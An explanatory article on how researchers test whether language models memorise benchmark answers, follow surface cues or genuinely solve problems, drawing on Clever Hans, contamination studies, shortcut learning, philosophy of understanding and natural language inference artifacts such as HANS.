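# Memorisation or understanding in large language models: what tests that remove surface cues show

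## Surface cues and the tests that remove them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, called the training data, by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. Further training turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which responds to the text a user enters, called the prompt. When a model does a task from a few worked examples at the start of the prompt, without further training, researchers call this in-context learning. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

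To measure what a model can do, researchers give it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions (items) with known answers, and report the share it gets right. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, the chance level.

Suppose a school maths benchmark contains this item: "Maya has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5. How many are left?" Three boxes of 12 make 36 pencils, and 36 − 5 = 31. A model can arrive at 31 in several ways. A solver works it out as above. A memoriser has seen the question and its answer in the training data and reproduces them. Verbatim memorisation is recall of the exact text seen in training, and contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. A shortcut user follows a rule that gives right answers on the benchmark without doing the task its makers wanted to measure. One such rule is "multiply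 the first two numbers, and if the word 'left' appears, subtract the third", which ignores the situation the question describes. These three types are simplified, since a real model may use a different method on each item, and memory and understanding are harder to separate than the types suggest.

Published benchmarks contain many items that can be answered from memory or by word association. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has read the definition of "appeal to ignorance" can answer from memory, but the term is hard to derive otherwise. In another of the paper's examples, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right option, "populated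 areas".

That association is a surface cue. A surface cue is a feature of a question's wording, such as a name, a label or a telltale word, that helps a model answer even though the task as defined does not depend on it. Contamination can also raise scores, even when the model has not seen the test questions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or only on its format may score higher than they would on unseen material.

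### Clever Hans

The standard illustration is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who, around 1904, appeared to read, spell and do sums by tapping out answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes varying one thing at a time. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner could see it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see it. For the sums, Hans's owner whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total for the same kind of sum.

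Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which the questioner made unintentionally as the taps reached the right number.

Discomfort from the blinders could not explain Hans's failures, because he wore them in both conditions and did well as soon as the questioner stepped into view. Pfungst also alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not, so that tiredness could not explain the difference either. In current terms, he was ruling out an auxiliary demand, a difficulty that a test adds and that is not part of the ability being measured. Rewriting questions for language models can also add such a difficulty, since the new wording may be longer, stranger or less clear than the old.

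Machine-learning researchers use the term "Clever Hans effect", after the horse. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, uses it to mean strong performance that relies on irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the correct labels in a dataset.

### Three ways to change a question

A cue-removal test deletes or replaces a surface cue, keeps the task the same, and compares scores before and after. Researchers often run it alongside two related designs. One hides information the answer depends on, and the other changes the content so that a different answer becomes correct. The table applies all three to the example of Maya's pencils.

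| Version | Wording | Right answer | Memoriser | Shortcut user | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5. How many are left? | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Sentence hidden | How many are left? | none | 31, if the remaining text triggers recall | a guess | a guess, or "cannot tell" |
| Renamed | Tomas has 3 crates of 12 lemons and gives away 5. How many are left? | 31 | a guess, or 31 if recall tolerates the change | 31 | 31 |
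| Invented nouns | Maya has 3 blims of 12 tovets and gives away 5. How many are left? | 31 | a guess, or 31 if recall tolerates the change | 31 | 31 |
| Cue word replaced | Maya has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5. How many does she have now? | 31 | probably 31 | 36 | 31 |
| New numbers | Maya has 4 boxes of 10 pencils and gives away 7. How many are left? | 33 | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| New relation | Maya has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 2 boxes. How many pencils are left? | 12 | 31 | 34 | 12 |

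In the table, the shortcut user scores as well as the solver on tests with new names, invented nouns or new numbers, because its rule still works. It fails only when the edit changes the word "left" or breaks the pattern of multiplying and subtracting. A model can therefore pass a cue-removal test because the researchers removed a cue it was not using.

A **partial-input test** shows the model only part of the question, which should not be enough to answer it. If the missing words carry information that the answer needs, the score should fall to chance. Chance has to be worked out carefully, though. Suppose the pencil item has the options 20, 31, 36 and 41, and the model sees only "How many are left?" and those four numbers. A model that has learned to avoid the largest number whenever "left" appears will be right one time in three instead of one in four, without knowing anything about Maya.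 Over a whole benchmark, small advantages like this produce a score above chance.

Memory can produce a much larger excess. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut off maths problems partway through and had models continue them. Given the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, which concerns perfect powers and the number 2²⁴, word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, made up a different question and answered that.

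The maths version of Qwen received the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems. It reproduced the remaining 40% exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right final answer in 53.6%. On a version of LiveMathBench newer than the model, the same test yielded 0% exact completions and 2% right answers. Since these problems have open answers, guessing rarely succeeds, and the contrast between the two sets is hard to explain except by contamination. However, a score at chance does not show that a model solves problems rather than recalling them, because a model that has memorised them but needs the full text to recall them would also score at chance.

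**Invariance tests** change parts of the input that should not affect the answer, so the score should stay the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses this name for tests whose edits range from typos and added web links to synonyms and swapped names. For example, whether an airline passenger's tweet is positive or negative should not depend on the destination. Swapping place names in such tweets changed the classification by Google's commercial sentiment service in 20.8% of cases, and swapping people's names changed it in 15.1%. The systems tested are long out of date, but the test design is still in everyday use.

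One common form is renaming, which replaces names or symbols consistently throughout a problem so that its structure and solutions stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested two models that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing a name in both questions doesn't affect the correct answer, but changing it in only one makes the questions different, as when one asks about the population of England and the other about the population of Turkey. Which test design the edit belongs to therefore depends on where it is made. The models failed about 10% of the time when the name changed in both questions and about a third of the time when it changed in only one.

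Replacements also differ in how far they stray from ordinary language. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) has a three-step scale for maths problems, in which an apple becomes a banana, then an elephant, then something from a fantasy story, while the solution stays the same. Invented words go further still. For puzzles about how languages form their numbers, *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) describes replacing each meaningful word part with a "dummy word" made from random fragments, so that knowledge of real languages does not directly help.

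A model may recognise a familiar problem from its structure even when every name has changed, which is called re-identification. The problem about Tomas and his lemons, for example, still gives the numbers 3, 12 and 5 in the same order and ends with the same question. If the model recognises the problem, its score will hold up for reasons unrelated to solving it. Strange words such as "blims" and "tovets" can instead lower the score by confusing the solver. A lower score is therefore evidence about understanding only if such explanations can be excluded.

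**Some tests change the content so that the right answer changes.** The model's answer should then change to match. These tests detect memorisation that renaming may miss, because a recalled answer is now wrong and can be recognised as the answer to the original problem. If Maya now has 4 boxes of 10 and gives away 7, the right answer is 33, and an answer of 31, which was right for the original problem, is evidence that the model recalled it.

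Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, combined this with an invariance test. They took school maths problems that reasoning models could solve without writing out any steps, which might reflect either quick internal calculation or recall. Then they changed one number in each problem, or paraphrased the problem and kept its numbers. A model that has memorised a problem should repeat the old answer when a number changes, and may fail when the wording changes. A model that can solve the problem should answer correctly in both cases.

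When a number in the problem was changed and the models wrote no steps, they still gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts on roughly 30% of the problems. When they could write out their reasoning, the share usually fell below 25%, and for the largest model it was mostly under 20%. These figures are upper bounds on recall, since around a tenth of the edits left the right answer unchanged. On paraphrased problems, without written steps, accuracy was typically above 70%. The same models therefore showed some recall and a good deal of recalculation on the same benchmark.

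A test can change the rules of arithmetic as well as the numbers. *MatheMagic* (2025) does this, for instance by swapping the meanings of + and ×, so that 15 + 4 equals 60. Under that rule Maya's calculation, 3 × 12 − 5, gives 10, and a model that answers 31 has used ordinary arithmetic. It could have done so because it memorised the item or just because it has a strong habit of multiplying, and the test alone can't show which.

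A test can also keep the phrasing of a riddle but remove the trick. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) includes riddle-like questions whose literal reading is correct. Nine models looked for an inventive answer in 49.7% of those trials, compared with 82.7% for genuine riddles. The models therefore responded to the missing trick, but the riddle-like phrasing still led them away from the literal reading in about half of the trials.

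### Stating the size of a drop

The score drop is the fall in accuracy after cues are removed. If a model gets 80% of the original items right on a four-option test and 60% of the changed ones, the drop is 20 percentage points, or a quarter of the original score. Guessing gives 25% on average, so the model's margin above chance falls from 55 points to 35, a loss of about 36%.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, use the margin above chance and report the share that a model keeps:

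$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{after}} - c}{s_{\text{before}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is the score before or after the change, and $c$ is the chance level. An R of 100 means no loss, and an R of 0 means the score fell to chance. In the example, R is 64.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. If a weaker model falls from 45% to 30% on the same test, it loses 15 points, fewer than the stronger model's 20, but it also loses a third of its original score and 75% of its margin above chance. The weaker model therefore looks more robust than the stronger one when the drop is reported in points, but much less robust when it is reported in either of the other ways.

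Raw accuracy can also exaggerate the effect of removing information, because a damaged question may push a model towards giving one answer over and over. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns from a test of whether one sentence follows from another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items, up from 52% on the intact text. It kept 22% of its margin above chance by raw accuracy, but 49% after they corrected for its general preference among the answers.

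Studies differ in which of these figures they report, and some report none of them. Ribeiro and colleagues report failure rates. In an invariance test, the failure rate is the share of items on which the prediction changes when it should not. Calculating it requires no answer key, and it can be high even when accuracy does not change. If ten items in a hundred flip from right to wrong and ten others flip from wrong to right, the score drop is zero but the failure rate is at least 20%. A drop of "20%" in an abstract may mean a fall from 80% to either 60% or 64%, and readers need the original score and the number of options to compare one study's figure with another's.

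## What memorisation, shortcuts and understanding each mean

The memoriser, the shortcut user and the solver all answer 31 to Maya's pencil problem. Everyday words don't distinguish them clearly. For example, "remembering" a text can mean knowing every word of it or only what it was about. Researchers also use "memorisation" to mean several different things, which causes some of their disagreements.

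### Memory for wording and memory for meaning

Verbatim memorisation is the narrowest notion. Nwadike and colleagues note that it typically survives only small changes to the wording. A clear example is Qwen completing maths problems from their opening words.

Psychologists separate this from memory for gist, in which the meaning remains after the wording fades. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store two traces of an experience. *The distinctions of false and fuzzy memories* (1998) describes a verbatim trace, which corresponds to an item's surface form, and a gist trace, which corresponds to its meaning and relations. Someone who reads Maya's problem today may recall next week that a girl gave away some pencils and had 31 left, but not whether the pencils came in boxes or packets.

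According to Loterre's thesaurus entry *fuzzy trace theory*, one principle of the theory is that some cues favour verbatim retrieval and others favour gist. The findings that led to the theory include an association between worse verbatim memory and better reasoning (Reyna, 2012, *A new intuitionism*).

In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) borrow the two terms for tests on stories, using them to describe styles of recall without making any claim about neural mechanisms. Even in that limited sense, memory for gist helps explain re-identification, because the gist of Maya's problem does not include her name.

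Some memories fit neither category well. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes models that assemble a memory from several partly overlapping training texts. Nwadike and colleagues also mention the "reversal curse", in which a model answers a question correctly in one direction but fails in the other. A person who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can also say which country Canberra is the capital of. A model that can't do this has not fully retained the relation, even if it can answer a paraphrase of the original question.

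*FictionalQA* (2025) defines a sequence as memorised if a model is likely to output it, and a fact as memorised if the model can use it in a new task. To study both, the project generates documents about realistic but invented events, which should not appear elsewhere in a model's training data.

Contamination is a property of the training data, and it does not show what the model does with that data. A model may have seen a test question once among trillions of words and retained nothing from it. Nwadike and colleagues also describe a milder form, task contamination, in which the training data contains a benchmark's practice examples but not its test questions. They imagine a model that has seen three school maths problems of one kind and another that has seen 10,000. A search for copied test questions would find nothing in either case, but the first model may have to reason through the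 next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern.

### Rules that work for the wrong reason

A shortcut differs from memorisation because it works on questions the system has never seen. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

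They sort rules by where the rules fail. An overfitted rule gives right answers on the training examples but not on new examples from the same source. A shortcut also gets those new examples right, but fails on examples that differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works on both kinds of new examples. A model that has only memorised its training questions is an extreme case of overfitting. New questions of the same type expose this memorisation, but they don't expose a shortcut such as the pencil rule.

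Geirhos and colleagues also compare shortcut learning to a student, Bob, who learns a chapter on Hannibal by rote and gets a better grade than a classmate who cares about understanding it. Bob's grade is misleading, as the network's score is, but the network also succeeded on pictures it had not seen, whereas Bob would fail on a chapter he had not read.

A system may be able to work out an answer that it has also memorised. Most adults know by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 and could still add up seven eights. Recall can even be more reliable than working the answer out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, asked the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, to capitalise book titles. It got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 26.7% when it worked step by step. With an unusual rule that involved capitalising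 the first letter of the last word, accuracy fell to 47.8% for direct answers and rose to 53.1% for step-by-step answers.

The same paper uses "memorisation" in a broad sense. For each token the model writes (a token is a word or a piece of a word), Li and colleagues take the 20 likeliest candidates and measure how closely the model's ranking of them matches how often each one follows the same words in its training data. They count a high correlation as local memorisation. In one example, the model was asked to count how often "pitanga" appeared in a list of fruits. The answer is 6, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times", and the 5 had a correlation of 0.81. The model was probably following a common phrase, which it could do without having seen that list. This is closer to a shortcut than to recall of a text, and renaming the fruits might not remove it.

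### Comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues use "comprehension" to mean associations between tokens that produce right answers, even under paraphrase and minor changes, without a step-by-step search. Their example is the link between "people" and "populated areas" in the question about Sammy. This sense is weaker than the ordinary one, in which comprehension means understanding, because a system could have a great deal of it by following surface cues.

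They define reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer, through a chain of intermediate concepts. If $x$ is the question and $s_t$ the state after step $t$, then

$$s_1 = f_1(x), \qquad s_t = f_t(s_{t-1}),$$

and the search stops at the first step $k$ that meets a stopping condition $H(x, s_k) = 1$. The important part is that the choice of each operation $f_t$, and the number of steps, depend on what the earlier steps turned up. A system that always multiplies and then subtracts is following a fixed recipe, so it does not reason by this definition, even if it takes two steps.

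This distinguishes reasoning from understanding. Nwadike and colleagues take their distinction partly from Descartes, who contrasted deduction with intuition, the immediate and clear grasp of a point. A mathematician who sees at a glance why a proof works has not searched for anything, but most people would agree that the mathematician understands it.

### What understanding could consist in

Many philosophers tie understanding to what a person can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of unfamiliar engines and predict how changing one part will affect the others. It also reports Alison Hills's view that someone can accept a correct explanation because another person told them it was true, yet hardly understand it. For example, someone may believe that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the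 very needy, but have only a dim idea of how the two claims are connected. Hills requires "cognitive control", the ability to draw a variety of inferences from the connection. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, also holds that one must grasp a correct explanation as well as have it, and takes grasping to require the ability to recognise instances of the properties the explanation mentions.

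Emily Sullivan, whose view the encyclopedia also reports, doubts that such abilities set understanding apart, because knowledge requires them too. For example, I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have noticed if it had been green.

A behavioural account goes further than any of this and says that understanding simply is a pattern of right responses that holds when the questions vary. A process account says that the responses must also come about in the right way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, develop a process account with three levels, each tied to a kind of internal organisation:

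- Conceptual understanding requires an internal representation that links the many ways in which one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the representation affected what the model wrote.
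- State-of-the-world understanding requires links between such representations, as between Michael Jordan and basketball player.
- Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that connects many facts, in place of a separate memory for each.

Beckmann and Queloz's evidence for the third level includes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if one rule had replaced a long list. They think crude mechanisms still exist alongside sophisticated ones in the same model, so the useful question is which of them handles a given task.

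### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block made the classic argument against behavioural accounts in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He disputes the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagines programmers who store in a machine every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. Each time the questioner types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and replies with its next line.

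The machine would pass an hour-long test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Brilliant play by this method is no evidence that the man himself is brilliant.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block uses a rough figure of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> strings for a conversation of 100 sentences. Even a smaller table, with one reply for each sequence of questions, would need 10<sup>90</sup> entries by the sixth question, more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber bases a defence of behavioural tests on this impossibility. His blog post *In support of behavioral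 tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper whose title states that no memorising machine can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation.

Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His answer works against that claim, but Shieber's point still holds as a point about evidence. If no real system could pass a long, open conversation by lookup, then passing one is good evidence that a system isn't using lookup, whatever understanding is.

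Benchmarks lack this protection, since a table for MATH-500 needs only 500 rows. Suppose a program generates versions of Maya's problem from 1,000 names, 100 objects and 50 containers, with any two-digit value for each of the three numbers. That gives about 3.6 trillion versions, so storing each one is a poor method. But a table that ignores the nouns needs only 729,000 rows, and the rule "multiply, then subtract" needs no table. As variation increases, pure memorisation becomes impractical much sooner than a shortcut does.

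### The proof learned by heart

A student has memorised a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

$$(2a+1) + (2b+1) = 2(a+b+1).$$

A student writes in an exam, without thinking about it, that the sum of two odd numbers is even. When a teacher asks why afterwards, she explains that an odd number leaves one over when you pair things up, and that two leftovers make a pair. When the teacher asks about three odd numbers, she says the sum is odd because one leftover remains. Her classmate writes the same line in the exam but can't answer either question.

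On a behavioural account, she understands the proof and he does not, as their answers to the follow-up questions show. A process account is harder to apply, because both students answered the exam question by retrieving a line of algebra. Judged only by how it was produced, neither answer shows understanding. To credit her with understanding, a process account must also include the processes she could have used. She can give a memorised answer and still understand the proof, because "memorised" describes how she produced an answer on one occasion and "understands" describes a standing capacity.

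The classmate could also memorise the answers to the teacher's two questions. He would then pass, and the teacher would need a third question. If he kept memorising answers, he would become a small version of Block's machine, though any human student would soon find it easier to learn how odd numbers work.

### Reasoning on the way to a memorised answer

Machine learning once treated memorising and generalising as rivals. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, argue that useful systems need both. A language model should learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also store the exception "went". In their mathematical model, a training example $x$ with $d$ components receives the label

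$$y = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sign}\left(w_\star \cdot x / \sqrt{d}\right) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{(rule)} \\ +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \quad \text{(fact)} \end{cases}$$

where $w_\star$ is a hidden list of weights that defines the rule. The learner does not know which labels are facts. Farné and colleagues score it twice, on recall of the facts and on new examples of the rule, and find that a network with enough spare capacity can do both. There can still be a trade-off, since a stronger penalty on large weights may improve the rule while harming recall.

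Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied how memorisation and reasoning interact inside a network. They trained small language models from scratch on two tasks and made 5% of the training answers false. In the first task, the models trained on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers. Each false answer differed from the true one in every digit, as in 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the true sum is 5485. No method of addition leads to 7143, so the model can only memorise it.

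The second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text stated separately that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen. A model that works out the answer must first identify Drew as Adam's mentor, but a model that has memorised a false answer to the whole question can skip that step.

By the end of training, the models answered new questions almost perfectly and also reproduced nearly all the false answers they had seen. Early in training, the addition model gave the true sums for almost all the falsely labelled problems, though it had never seen those sums as answers. It switched to the false ones only later. In grokking, models memorise first and generalise later, and Du and colleagues do not claim that the order they found is universal.

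The true answers were still present in the network after the switch. Du and colleagues read off the first digit of the answer that each layer of the addition model would give if it were the last. On falsely labelled sums, the third of the four layers gave the true digit about 50% of the time and the false digit about 10%. The final layer gave the true digit about 0% of the time and the false digit about 100%. The model was apparently still computing the correct sum and then replacing it with the false answer.

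This kind of reading can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond uses the word. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

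Du and colleagues did this with the questions about people by removing the traces of the middle person, such as Drew, from the model's internal state. The model became much worse at giving its memorised false answers, although the damage was milder than for answers it had to work out. It had been using Drew to recall an answer that was unrelated to Drew. In the addition model, they reset neurons in the later layers to the values those neurons would have had before the memorising began. This sharply weakened the memorised answers and left accuracy on new sums at 100%.

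These results count against treating memorising and reasoning as alternatives, at least for such models. Here the model worked out most of a true answer and used part of that work to retrieve a false one. A memorised answer is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot derive the right one. Du and colleagues suggest that when a small change to a question disrupts recall, the model may give the derived answer instead. If so, rewording questions could even raise a model's score on items it has memorised wrongly.

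How far this extends to large models is uncertain. The networks had four and eight layers, did not write out intermediate steps, and learned from data with few false answers. Du and colleagues expect the general ability to collapse if many more answers are false. There is also evidence that larger models treat reasoning and recall differently. Hong and colleagues argue that a single direction in a model's internal state governs the balance between reasoning and memorisation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which discusses their work, accepts that such a direction can separate questions that call for reasoning from those that call for factual recall. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' result, since a model's internal state can differ between the two kinds of question even if the model uses shared mechanisms to answer them.

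### What the answers alone can settle

On a behavioural account, a cue-removal test directly samples understanding. If a model gets fewer problems right when a name changes from Maya to Tomas, it understands such problems less well than its first score suggested, provided that the new version is no harder to read. But a finite set of variations can't distinguish a model that solves the problems from one that uses a shortcut giving the same answers on all of them. Adding more variations helps only if they change something the shortcut depends on.

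On a process account, the same scores are indirect evidence. They can make some processes very unlikely, such as looking up answers in a table of the original questions. They can't separate recall from derivation when both give the right answer, as with the two students in the exam. Changing the numbers can expose recall, but an answer of 7143 to 3012 + 2473 shows only the last stage of what the model did. Outsiders can rarely inspect the leading commercial models, so Nwadike and colleagues propose altering a step in the written reasoning that ought to matter and checking whether the final answer changes. If it stays the same, the written steps are weak evidence of how the model reached it.

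## Hiding part of the input: tests from natural language inference

People who can't inspect a model can still control what it reads. In 2018 two research groups tested benchmarks for natural language inference by withholding a sentence that systems should have needed. In this task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it definitely true), contradicts it or leaves it open, a case researchers call "neutral". For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the dogs may be running for some other reason.

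A system that reads only the hypothesis has no premise to compare it with, so it should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which scores about 34% on the Stanford dataset SNLI.

### The habits of paid annotators

SNLI contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Its makers showed paid online workers the caption of a photograph and asked for one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it labelled 67.0% of the test sentences correctly. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources, the same method scored 53.9% and 52.3%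 on two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on those test sets.

The classifier succeeded because the workers wrote in predictable ways. To write a true sentence quickly, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". To write a neutral one, they added an adjective or a purpose that the caption did not mention. To write a false one, they used "no" or "nobody", or described the people in the photograph as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photographs showed dogs. Length was another clue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

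The instructions may have taught the workers some of this. The example about the two dogs comes from SNLI's own guidelines, and its hypotheses contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts. Each sentence is a good example of its label, and the problem appears only when many share the same wording.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses from scratch. Generating sentences automatically did not always prevent the model from predicting labels without the premises. On one dataset that a program had built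 from linguists' annotations, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system that read both sentences had scored 80.6%.

Some success without the premise may reflect knowledge of the world. One of the ten datasets includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which anyone who knows some biology would accept on its own. Poliak and colleagues allow that using such knowledge may be part of understanding language, even if it goes against the spirit of the task. That argument does not extend to knowing that annotators like to write "nobody".

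Gururangan and colleagues also tested how far systems that read both the premise and the hypothesis depended on the same cues. They divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the system relied heavily on the cues. But a system that followed exactly the same cues as the classifier would score 0% on the hard items, because the classifier got all of them wrong. The score of 72.7% is hard to explain unless the system was also using information from the premise.

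*HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison with specific phrases. For example, 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" had the label "contradiction". The study compared test items in which such phrases pointed to the right label with items in which every such phrase pointed to a wrong one. InferSent, an older system, scored 97.2% on the first group and 58.9% on the second. RoBERTa, a stronger model pretrained on a large body of general text, scored 98.9% and 75.8%. RoBERTa's score fell less than InferSent's, but it still dropped 23 points when the phrases pointed to a wrong label.

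### Cues in the overlap between two sentences

Hiding the premise can't reveal a cue that involves both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused the premise's words. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fit that rule and only 261 break it. To test this suspicion, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* introduced HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. HANS shows the model both sentences and keeps the cue but changes the relation between the sentences, so a model that follows the cue makes predictable mistakes.

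The table lists the three forms of the rule that HANS targets, with BERT's accuracy for each. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and McCoy and colleagues trained it further on MultiNLI.

| Faulty rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT's accuracy when the rule misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything made from the premise's words follows from it | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
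| Any unbroken run of the premise's words follows | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| Any complete grammatical unit in the premise follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set and between 95% and 99% on the HANS pairs for which the rule works. HANS has only two answers, so guessing would score 50%, but BERT scored far lower on the pairs for which the rule fails. A model that merely had trouble with the sentences would make mistakes in both directions, whereas BERT kept answering "entailment". Three other systems behaved similarly.

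McCoy and colleagues also gave the sentences to people. Online workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists 97%, so HANS itself adds some difficulty. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' one-sided errors.

To find out whether BERT was unable to learn the distinction or had too little reason to learn it from its training data, the researchers added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MultiNLI, and trained the model again. It then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, which suggests that the problem was the data. But the model might simply have learned the templates, so in further runs they withheld some types of sentence from training and tested the model on those. It coped with some but failed completely on others, scoring 0% on valid inferences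 from passive sentences such as "The authors were supported by the tourists". Its training had still included many passive premises from which the hypothesis did not follow, so it had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails anything.

### Making the cue words useless

The argument task in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) allowed a neater solution. A system reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. That seemed too good, since nothing in the data explains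 what a monopoly or a search engine is.

The wording of the statements helped predict the right answer. The word "not" appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of the items, and that statement was the right one in 61% of those items. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the statements alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised this to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. They add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the full 77%. The sum is not very convincing, because each figure is the best of 20 runs on a small dataset and the two gains might overlap.

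Their next experiment is much stronger. Each wrong statement in the dataset was written to support the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao could add a copy of every item with the claim negated and the answers swapped. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right statement becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. Each pair of statements now occurs twice, with opposite right answers. Any rule that uses only the statements, however subtle, is therefore right on one copy and wrong on the other, and scores 50% overall.

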